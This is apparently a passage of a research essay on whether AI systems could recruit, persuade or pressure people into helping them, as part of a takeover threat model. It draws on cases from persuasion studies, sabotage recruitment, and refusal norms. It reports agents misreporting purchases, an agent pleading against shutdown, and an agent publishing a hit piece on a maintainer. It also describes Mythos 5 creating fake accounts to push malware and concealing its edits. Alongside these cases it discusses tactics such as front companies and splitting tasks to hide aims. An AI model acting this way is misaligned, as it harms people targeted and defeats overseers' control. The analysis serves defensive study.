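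Hiring people was easier for Luna than managing them. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Next Web. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but lost track of its own attendance policy and took no further action for months. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that the same employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, and the employee went anyway. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs had told it to look up its policy.

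A more capable AI could presumably remember a staff handbook, but it might still struggle to supervise many people at once. In another Andon Labs experiment, about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that the agent is "really good" at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at a time. An AI directing a building site would have to handle far more than a hundred tasks at once.

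### Asking without an employer

The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass less support than Luna had. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), Cass had email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks to show what it could do. It designed a novelty mug and set up an online shop without being told how.

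Fry's team then told Cass that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold something by nine the next morning. Cass pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London and emailed a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI and would be shut down if it sold nothing, but it made no money.

This tells us little about how people respond to an AI in need. Most unsolicited emails get no reply, and the recipients may have disliked the mug or assumed the story was a marketing trick. To find out whether it mattered that the seller was an AI, someone would have to send the same appeal from a person.

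Cass would also have been bad at keeping a plot secret. Fry joined a group chat under the name George and claimed that Cass could save its memory only by disclosing everything. Cass had instructions not to share anything sensitive with George, but it gave him its passwords and then posted them on a public website. An AI that hires strangers for a secret project has to deal with many people who might try to trick it in a similar way.

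Cass had a payment card from its makers, but a self-described AI agent that emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier did not. Schneier published its email in September 2026 in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 in cryptocurrency into $10. Its operator had told it not to borrow an identity, forge documents or deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asked.

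The agent reported that no identity check had stopped it in 20 hours, because other obstacles came first. Some websites required puzzles meant to exclude software, and others treated its internet address or its new accounts as suspicious. The freelance sites Upwork and Fiverr would have paid too late for its deadline. A person may have written the email, as one of Schneier's readers suggested. But if the account is accurate, earning the first few dollars can be harder for an AI than spending them, although an AI with months to spare could wait for the freelance sites to pay.

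### People paid to commit sabotage

Russia's campaign of sabotage in Europe is a harder test of what strangers will do for money, because the work is criminal and the people ordering it want to stay hidden. Since many European countries expelled Russian diplomats and spies in 2022, Russia has relied more on recruits it finds online. Like an AI, their handlers give orders from a distance and can't do the job themselves.

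Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted 34 Russian attacks in Europe in 2024, up from 12 in 2023 and 3 in 2022. Paid recruits appear in several of the court cases that followed, though they didn't carry out all of the attacks.

In May 2024 a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said the organisers had promised the teenager a BMW and €10,000. Police made the arrest within days, and in November 2025 a court sentenced the teenager to three years and four months.

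Dylan Earl, a young British man, arranged an arson attack in March 2024 on a London warehouse that was sending supplies to Ukraine. The fire caused about £1 million of damage. Earl knew that the contact he was messaging represented Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, and in October 2025 he was sentenced to 17 years in prison. A jury convicted three other men of aggravated arson, a charge that didn't require prosecutors to prove the men knew Russia was involved. According to messages read at the trial, Earl's contact complained that the group had acted without approval and said it would now be impossible to pay.

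Some recruits start with less serious work. In December 2023 a court in Lublin, Poland, convicted 14 people from Ukraine, Belarus and Russia of belonging to a spy network. Members had put up propaganda posters and watched railway lines, and the network had planned to derail trains carrying aid to Ukraine. Someone who has taken money to put up posters may find it harder to refuse the next request, especially if the handler can threaten to expose them.

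These cases show that some people will knowingly commit a serious crime for money, even if they don't know whom it serves. The recruits were often careless, and the police caught them. But court records don't show how often such plots fail, because they leave out people who refused the offer, took the money and disappeared, or were never caught. They also reveal little about how many ordinary people would accept, since handlers look for people who are young, short of money or already involved in crime.

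Russia could also accept high losses among its recruits. A handler who needs one fire can lose several arsonists and still succeed, and nobody has to maintain anything afterwards. An AI could use people in the same way to damage its opponents, but it would find it harder to build anything if its workers kept getting arrested.

### Errands and long projects

People readily do short, simple jobs for pay, whether or not the client explains them. An AI could also pay for many of them. Suppose a project consists of 200 errands at RentAHuman's median price of $25, and workers fail to complete one in ten. If the AI reposts each failed errand until somebody completes it, it needs about 200 / 0.9 = 222 attempts. If it pays for every attempt, the project costs around $5,600 before the site's fees.

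This calculation assumes that a failed errand does no damage and that any stranger can take over from the last one. That is true of photographing buildings but not of wiring a data centre. The electricians need training, have to return day after day and must understand one another's work, and a mistake can ruin what others have already done. They will also notice that they are building a data centre. The AI could try to hide this by splitting the work into small tasks, but it would then lose much of what makes a skilled team useful.

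None of the cases above shows a hidden AI getting skilled, sustained and secret work from people. Luna got sustained work, but openly and with a human company as the legal employer. Russia's recruits did secret work that was mostly brief and unskilled. North Korea's IT workers have held skilled jobs under false names for long periods, so a remote deception can last. But the impostors in that case were employees of real companies with payrolls.

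An AI acting through a respectable company might be able to hire skilled workers for years without needing them to keep a secret. Electricians build data centres every day for companies they know little about, and they have no reason to ask who makes the decisions as long as they are paid. The AI would only have to hide its own aims. The company, with its bank account, licences and legal duties as an employer, would therefore matter more to the plan than any individual worker's willingness.

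### What labour platforms could withhold

A labour platform can refuse to advertise a job. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules based on signs such as requests to create accounts or move the conversation off the site. They applied the rules to the 303 listings and flagged 52, of which they considered 51 abusive and one harmless.

The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after deciding which of these listings were abusive. The paper also counts abusive listings inconsistently, since its six classes contain only 35. More importantly for an AI takeover, the rules are meant to detect fraud and don't flag 83 per cent of the listings, so they would be unlikely to flag a task such as a ten-minute walk in Porto.

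A platform could therefore verify every client's identity and require anyone who uses an AI agent to name a person responsible for it. A front person could pass the check, as at a bank, but investigators would later have someone to question.

The platform could also require clients to state a purpose for each job. Some honest clients have good reasons for secrecy, such as a company that sends mystery shoppers to its own stores, but they could explain the purpose to the platform in confidence. An AI could make up explanations, but it would have to keep hundreds of them consistent with the jobs, and a worker who arrived to find something different would have a reason to complain.

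The platform can also see patterns that its workers can't. A worker asked to photograph one entrance to a power station may not be suspicious, but the platform can see that the same client has requested photographs of every entrance. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend limiting how quickly each account can post jobs and requiring a human to approve riskier requests. They also recommend that the software connecting agents to these platforms block some kinds of job unless a person approves them. A client who spread the jobs over several platforms would be harder to detect, just as a customer who rents a few chips from each of several cloud providers is.

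RentAHuman could easily label listings accurately, since it already knows which channel each one came through. But an AI will be reluctant to identify itself if it gains nothing by doing so. The agent that wrote to Schneier complained that websites blocked it whether or not it declared itself an AI, and Luna didn't disclose that it was an AI because it expected to lose applicants. A platform could give agents a reason to be honest by letting those with a label and a responsible owner hire people for harmless jobs. A misaligned AI might still hide what it is, but an unlabelled agent would then look more suspicious.

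Stricter platforms would push some clients elsewhere. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, involved abuse, and Russia's handlers found recruits through messaging apps. People who want quick money will also look for work wherever it is offered. Platforms can slow anonymous hiring and keep better records of it, but they can't prevent it unless messaging services and payment companies help.

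Workers can refuse too, and nobody has properly measured how often they would. YeckehZaare suggests showing people the same task with and without a plain list of what it requires, then asking whether they would accept it. A similar experiment could tell some people that the client was a verified company, tell others that it was an AI, and show the rest only a display name. If acceptance barely changed, telling workers who was paying them would offer little protection.

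## Whether persuasion, impersonation or pressure can secure help

An AI might need help from people who aren't looking for odd jobs, such as a company's finance officer or a volunteer who maintains free software. Either could approve something that a stranger hired for €9 could not. An AI might persuade such people, win their affection, pose as somebody they trust, or make it unpleasant for them to refuse.

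### Changing people's opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive setup shifted ratings about 16 points further than in a control group. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and better instructions by up to 27 per cent, while tailoring the arguments to each person did little. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

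Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared an AI with people who could earn a bonus for persuading. More than 1,200 participants took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, and some of them chatted with a persuader who steered them towards a right or a wrong answer. These participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68 per cent of the time and human persuaders about 60 per cent. For wrong answers, which cost participants a small amount of money, the figures were 46 and 35 per cent.

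*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the existing studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. There were few studies to pool, and the results depended heavily on the model, the type of conversation and the subject.

Newer models have beaten much stronger opponents. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited tournament winners, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers could win £1,000. The debaters chose the ten policies for discussion and did about eight hours of paid research. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their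 place.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders.

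The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while an AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited an AI to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

An AI posing as a person would have to keep to roughly human limits, since writing 300 words in a second would reveal that it was an AI. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

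Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the proportion of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. This would help an AI that had something to hide, although a false claim about who is paying for a delivery is easier to check than one about government policy.

### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions helps an AI only if somebody acts on them. In a final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested whether an AI could persuade people to donate money. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking to a canvasser or the AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than a control group, and those who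 had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more.

This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would not be much better than trained humans at this. But 21 pence is a very small sacrifice, and the money went to a well-known children's charity, so they could still be right about larger sacrifices.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the first experiment, those who had talked to the AI also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. The conversation had less effect on a duller task, in which participants could raise further money by clicking on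 a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. In the second, a model instructed to argue from facts was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. Experiments that measure only opinions are therefore a poor guide to what an AI could get people to do. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, which suggests that an AI might do better to look for people who already want something close to what it is asking for.

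Signing a petition is very different from letting a stranger into a laboratory. None of these experiments asked anyone to break a rule, risk a job or keep a secret. Obedience experiments in social psychology come closer, but people, not AI systems, gave the orders.

Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure, because an AI might need only a few helpers. Suppose that people's willingness to do a risky favour follows a bell curve, and that only those at least 3.5 standard deviations above the average would agree, or about 23 people in every 100,000. If a conversation made everyone more willing by 0.15 standard deviations, roughly the shift in support for the petitions in the second experiment, the number would rise to about 40, an increase of about 70 per cent. Nobody has tested whether conversations shift the most willing people as much as the average person. An AI that approached 100,000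 people would also be refused by nearly all of them, and any of them could report it.

An AI would also have to get the attention of the people it wants to persuade. People in a paid study will sit through a 14-minute conversation, but a busy official might stop reading after the first message.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the debates, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, people who had talked to the AI were no more generous than others. This fading offers more protection when the help has to continue. An electrician who has to come back every day for a year may stop coming, but someone who has already sent money or handed over a password can't undo it by having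 second thoughts.

### People who act for a chatbot

An AI can more easily hold the attention of someone who is fond of it. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post, Adele Lopez described people who seemed to be working on behalf of chatbot personas, the characters a chatbot takes on in conversation. Lopez read at least several hundred Reddit accounts by hand for it.

The pattern began around April 2025, mostly among users of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. A user would announce that a persona had "awakened" and then fill their account with posts that the AI had largely written. Many users went on to publish prompts that would bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, save files so that a persona could continue on another company's model, or campaign for AI rights. Some posted long manifestos that they hoped would end up in the training data of future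 models. In one case, two personas exchanged encoded messages that the people relaying them presumably couldn't read.

These users come closer to knowing helpers than almost anyone in the best-known takeover stories, because they knew they were dealing with an AI and did what they believed it wanted. However, they mostly contributed time and online posts.

The evidence has serious gaps. Lopez could see only people who posted in public, and had few full transcripts of their conversations, so it is often unclear whether the user or the AI suggested a project. Lopez thought that people with an interest in mysticism, a history of heavy drug use or a mental illness were more susceptible, but this is an impression from the accounts that turned up, with no comparison group. Nobody knows how common the behaviour was. As an illustration, 20,000 such users would have been about one in 10,000 of the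 190 million people who Lopez says were using ChatGPT each day.

It is even less certain what the personas were doing. Lopez considers three possibilities, which may overlap: the personas want friendship and recognition, they spread like parasites, or they are making a clumsy first attempt at a takeover. Lopez thinks they are most likely accidental parasites. On this view, personas that get their users to post about them become more common, whether or not any AI intends it.

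One reader of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the users may have believed they had met a sentient being in trouble and wanted to help it. The reader compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects its hosts, without asking what Christians believe. Lopez accepted that many users acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thought they also enjoyed a sense of importance that the AI had encouraged.

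The reader's explanation fits most of the behaviour without assuming that the AI had any aims. These cases are therefore better evidence that some people will work for an AI without pay than that an AI acted for its own ends, for which they are weak evidence. A misaligned AI could use people acting on their own wishes if those wishes happened to suit it.

Users' affection also helped keep GPT-4o available. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, and some grieved as if a friend or partner had died. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Lopez credits GPT-4o with inspiring the campaign and warns that future models will know the tactic works.

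But customers often complain when a company withdraws something they like, and there is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised anything. Its users had their own reasons to object, since they had lost a companion or a writing tool they preferred to its replacement. Their complaints still won the model permission to keep running, until OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

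Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expected this kind of attachment to become a political force. In an August 2025 essay, he warned that companies could soon build AI that seemed conscious, and that many people would believe in its consciousness strongly enough to demand rights, welfare protections and even citizenship for AIs. He wanted companies not to design AI to seem like a person. If campaigners did win AIs the right to own property and sign contracts, an AI would no longer need a front person.

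Suleyman's warning assumes that an AI's apparent consciousness would be an illusion. People who think an AI might be conscious have a moral reason to take its side, and would not accept that they had been fooled. Whether or not the AI was conscious, these helpers would be sincere, so a bank or a regulator would face the same difficulty.

### Faked colleagues

An employee may do what a manager asks within minutes, without the months that affection can take to develop. In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. Reassured, the employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million, or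 $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

The Arup employee did something far more costly than anyone in the persuasion experiments, but with no change of opinion, because it seemed like ordinary work for a trusted boss. Impersonation is therefore useful for getting help that people would never knowingly give. As far as anyone knows, the fraudsters were human criminals, so the case shows a capability that an AI might use but is not evidence about AIs' goals.

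Criminals can impersonate people successfully without fake video. The FBI received 21,442 complaints in 2024 about business email compromise, in which someone poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. The reported losses were about $2.8 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. Most victims never see a face or hear a voice, so better fakes would probably also fool people who are more cautious.

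The standard defence is to confirm the request through a second channel. The employee hangs up and calls the manager on a number from the company's own records, not one that came with the request. However good the imitation was, this call reaches the real manager unless the impostor also controls the second channel. If a fake call fools one employee in five, and the impostor controls the second channel in one case in twenty, the fraud succeeds once in a hundred attempts, provided the two are independent.

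The channels used to verify a request may not be independent, because an intruder inside a company's network might control its email, chat and telephone directory together. Asking a question that only the real person could answer is a useful alternative. In 2024, a caller who sounded like Ferrari's chief executive hung up when an executive at the company grew suspicious and asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended.

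People also skip these checks when a request seems urgent or secret. A payment system that won't release a large transfer without a second person's approval prevents a frightened junior employee from skipping the check.

Checking a request with a manager through a second channel proves only that the manager made it. If an AI has persuaded the manager, or if the manager routinely passes on an AI's recommendations, the manager will truthfully confirm the request.

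### Two maintainers under pressure

Researchers chose the goals in the persuasion experiments, and criminals chose the goal at Arup. In two cases from 2026, people gave an AI a task, and the AI appears to have decided on its own to pressure somebody who stood in its way. Both cases involved maintainers of open-source software. Anybody can use such software and offer changes to it, but the maintainer is the gatekeeper who decides which changes to accept.

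Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent offered a small improvement to the library's speed, and Shambaugh turned it down (Willison, 2026). Matplotlib requires a human to take part in any new contribution. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh adds that he had set this task aside for new programmers to learn from, and that this learning opportunity would be wasted on an AI.

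The agent, called MJ Rathbun, responded by publishing an article that attacked Shambaugh by name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The agent also accused him of "gatekeeping", which was true in the sense that he could refuse contributions.

Shambaugh did not give way. He published his own account, and the project later decided that the improvement wasn't worth accepting from anyone. But he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked to the agent's article and not to his reply or the original discussion. The count is informal, but it suggests that an AI could bring public criticism on people who refuse it, even when they don't change their decision.

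The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to a follow-up post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had asked the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, supervised it very little, and neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. The agent's instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right. The agent could edit those instructions, so it is unclear who wrote each line.

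No outsider can confirm the operator's story. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent later apologised. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its account became inactive.

The other case was more serious and is better documented. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI left the agents free to use the internet and switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)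 reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

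The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated analysis system. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that the margin had been narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on somebody being alert.

Other AIs were also potential helpers. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and some later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. An AI that can get help from other AIs needs help from fewer people, though the messages also left more evidence for investigators.

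AISI concludes that Mythos 5 was trying to complete the challenge. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or specifically forbidden it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because Mythos 5 also overstepped in runs where it had what it needed.

Mythos 5 may have believed that the maintainer was part of the test. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

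Neither agent seems to have been seeking power or anything else beyond its task. MJ Rathbun was trying to get code accepted, and Mythos 5 was trying to retrieve data. Both cases are still more relevant to a takeover than the Arup fraud, because the AI apparently chose pressure as a means to its goal. A misaligned AI would also meet people who refused, and it would have at least as much reason to pressure them.

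Both attempts failed, but the maintainers were in a good position to refuse. They didn't depend on the agents for money, and their projects lost little or nothing by rejecting a change. The arguments also took place in public, where other people could examine the code. An AI that knew an embarrassing secret, or that approved its target's pay, could apply much more pressure in private. Shambaugh also worries that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people.

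Fake supporters help only if the gatekeeper counts supporters. A project that accepts code only after a known person has vouched for it can ignore a hundred new accounts as easily as one. Matplotlib's rule about human involvement similarly gave Shambaugh a reason to refuse that did not depend on how well the agent argued.

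## Whether professionals refuse, and when refusal stops a plan

The maintainers who turned AI agents away could argue in public, and at least one could cite a rule. Many people whose help a takeover might need would have to refuse alone, while someone who seemed to be in charge told them to go ahead. Psychologists have studied that situation since the 1960s, though with humans, not AIs, giving the orders.

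### Orders from a stranger

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, told volunteers to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor, but the volunteers didn't know that. An experimenter in the room told them to continue whenever they hesitated. In the first version he published, all 40 volunteers went up to 300 volts, and 26 (65 per cent) went on to 450.

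In two other versions, far fewer volunteers obeyed. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only about one in five continued to the final 450-volt shock, and some lied about the shocks they were giving. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 real volunteers continued to the end. An AI would usually have to give its orders from a distance, which seems to weaken them. It would also have a reason to keep its helpers apart, since one person's refusal makes it easier for the next person to refuse.

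Unlike Milgram's volunteers, nurses have professional rules that can support a refusal. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues described an experiment in which a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 hospital nurses separately. He told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten and promised to sign the paperwork later. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not on the approved list, and hospital rules barred nurses from taking telephone orders from doctors they didn't know. Even so, 21 of the 22 were ready to give the drug, actually a harmless pill, before an observer stopped them.

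The researchers also described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would refuse. Surveys of whether people would help a suspicious AI may be just as misleading.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar experiment in 1977 and got nearly the opposite result. Their caller used the name of a real doctor and ordered an overdose of a drug the nurses knew, and the nurses were free to talk to one another. Only 2 of the 18 nurses were prepared to give it. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 35 per cent, but that is still far below Hofling's rate.

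Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether knowing the drug or having colleagues to consult mattered more. Nurses may also have become readier to question doctors in the intervening decade. But knowledge and consultation are both plausible explanations, and an AI could make refusal less likely by limiting both. It could split a plan into small tasks, which would keep workers from understanding what they were doing, and hire them separately over the internet, which would leave them with nobody to ask.

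### When a machine does the job

A refusal norm also works only if somebody in the job shares it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI models respond when told to cheat. In one task, an agent reported ten die rolls for a person who earned more for higher numbers, and the most dishonest instruction was to report a six every time. In the other, the agent declared a person's income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, and the most dishonest instruction was to declare no income.

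Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, even though they lost money by disobeying. AI agents carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-rolling task.

Differences of this size compound when a scheme needs several people. Suppose a fraud needs five employees to comply, and each decides independently. If each has a 40 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is about 1 per cent. If five AI agents hold the same jobs and each has a 95 per cent chance of complying, it is about 77 per cent. If the agents were copies of one model, they would probably all comply or all refuse, as in the coups that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

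The stakes in the experiment were small, and the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, so newer ones may behave differently. The more lasting lesson is that an employer can change how often an AI refuses. When Köbis and colleagues added a reminder that dishonesty is unfair and harmful, three of the four models still mostly cheated at the die-rolling task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the die to the end of the user's instructions worked much better.

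Bans cover only the kinds of wrongdoing an employer foresees, while a human clerk can object to something that nobody thought to forbid. However, an employer can test an AI on ten thousand suspicious requests before giving it the job, which would be hard to do with a clerk.

People also seem to become less scrupulous when they hand a task to a machine. In experiments, about 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls. Others had a simple program do the reporting and set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15 per cent of them chose full accuracy. A manager who would never order a clerk to lie may therefore let an AI lie by telling it to increase profits, and then neither the clerk nor the manager is in a position to refuse.

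### How American states replaced their execution drugs

Even when professionals refuse, a plan can survive if somebody else agrees. One of the longest tests of this is the effort by drug companies, foreign governments and professional bodies to keep medicines and medical staff out of American executions.

According to Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*, Oklahoma's chief medical examiner, Jay Chapman, devised the standard method of lethal injection in 1977. It used sodium thiopental to make the prisoner unconscious, a second drug to paralyse the body and a third to stop the heart. *Lethal Injection for Execution* reports that Texas and then other states copied the method without asking for more medical advice. As a result, many states depended on the same anaesthetic.

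Doctors' ethical codes were an early obstacle to lethal injection. The American Medical Association forbids its members to take part in executions, including by choosing injection sites, starting a drip or monitoring the prisoner. In February 2006, two anaesthetists withdrew hours before California was due to execute Michael Morales. The state couldn't find a licensed replacement who would meet a judge's conditions, and it has not executed anyone since. The anaesthetists' refusal stopped one execution, and the delay gave courts and politicians time to stop the rest. Lawsuits prolonged the delay, and in 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom suspended executions. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Newsom announced plans to commute more than 500 death sentences.

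Other states did find medical staff. The code has limited force, partly because many doctors don't know it exists. In a survey that Neil Farber and colleagues published in 2001, 41 per cent of doctors said they would perform at least one of the tasks it forbids, and only 3 per cent knew of any guidelines on the subject.

The drug companies' refusals affected more states. Hospira, the only American maker of sodium thiopental, wanted to move production to Italy. The Los Angeles Times' *Demise of a death drug* (2011) reports that the Italian authorities demanded assurances that nobody would use the drug in executions. Hospira couldn't give them and stopped making the drug. A spokesman quoted in Vice's *Will the EU Kill America's Death Penalty* said the company feared that its Italian plant and employees could face liability. The legal risk in Italy therefore changed what Hospira would sell in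 the United States.

States then looked abroad for drugs. ACLU's *Uncle Sam's Drug-Seeking Behavior* describes Dream Pharma, a supplier with an office behind a London driving school, as the source for six states. Britain banned such exports, and in 2012 an American judge barred imports of thiopental over concerns about its quality, according to Common Dreams (2012).

By then, states had begun to replace thiopental with pentobarbital, another sedative. Amnesty International's *USA* (2011) quotes a complaint that Arizona announced the change on the eve of Donald Beaty's execution. Amnesty International USA's *Maryland Death Penalty Meets Globalization* recounts that Lundbeck, the Danish company that made pentobarbital, objected to its use in executions. In July 2011, Lundbeck told distributors not to supply prisons.

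The EU added both drugs to its export controls later that year. Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medicine quoted in Washington University in St. Louis' *Could obstacles to lethal injection lead to an end*, said exporters needed approval for every shipment of a drug that could be used in both medicine and executions. She thought the shortages might lead more states to abolish the death penalty.

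Missouri's response shows how quickly a determined buyer can find a substitute. In October 2013 the state planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, a common hospital anaesthetic. The governor postponed the execution because European controls on propofol could have disrupted surgery across the United States. Less than six weeks later, Missouri executed a different prisoner with pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy, which mixes medicines to order and so doesn't need to buy the finished drug from its manufacturer.

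Many states also kept their suppliers' identities secret, which protected the suppliers from lawsuits and protests. South Carolina carried out no executions between 2011 and 2024 because it could not get the drugs. In 2023 it passed a secrecy law and soon obtained pentobarbital. The prison director said this had taken more than 1,300 contacts with possible suppliers. Some were probably repeat calls, but the state needed only one supplier to agree.

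Executions also require very little pentobarbital. A typical execution that uses only this drug takes 5 grams, so 40 executions would take 200 grams. One willing pharmacy could supply every state that carries out executions for a year. Refusals would be much harder to get around for a plan that needed thousands of chips or a large building crew.

### Fewer executions, then more

The number of executions has fallen and risen again, but the drug shortage explains only part of this.

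| Year | Executions in the United States | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | Highest number since executions resumed in the 1970s |
| 2010 | 46 | The year before Hospira left the market |
| 2016 | 20 | Fewest since 1991 |
| 2021 | 11 | Fewest since 1988, partly because of the pandemic |
| 2025 | 47 | Most since 2009 |
| 2026, to 5 December | 41 | 40 by injection and one by firing squad |

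The 1999 and 2021 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Executions in the U.S. in 2021 hit a three-decade low* (2021), the 2016 figure from Pew Research Center (2016), and the 2025 figure from Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). Executions had already fallen by more than half before Hospira withdrew, and courts were also imposing fewer death sentences. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) cites a count of 1,993 people on death row, 47 per cent below the 2001 peak.

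The clearest evidence that refusals mattered comes from particular states. Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* reports that Louisiana went 15 years without an execution because it couldn't obtain drugs. The state resumed executions in 2025 using nitrogen gas, which kills by depriving a person of oxygen. Alabama had been the first state to use this method, in 2024. Three large gas companies said they wouldn't supply nitrogen for executions, but nitrogen makes up most of the air and many other firms sell it.

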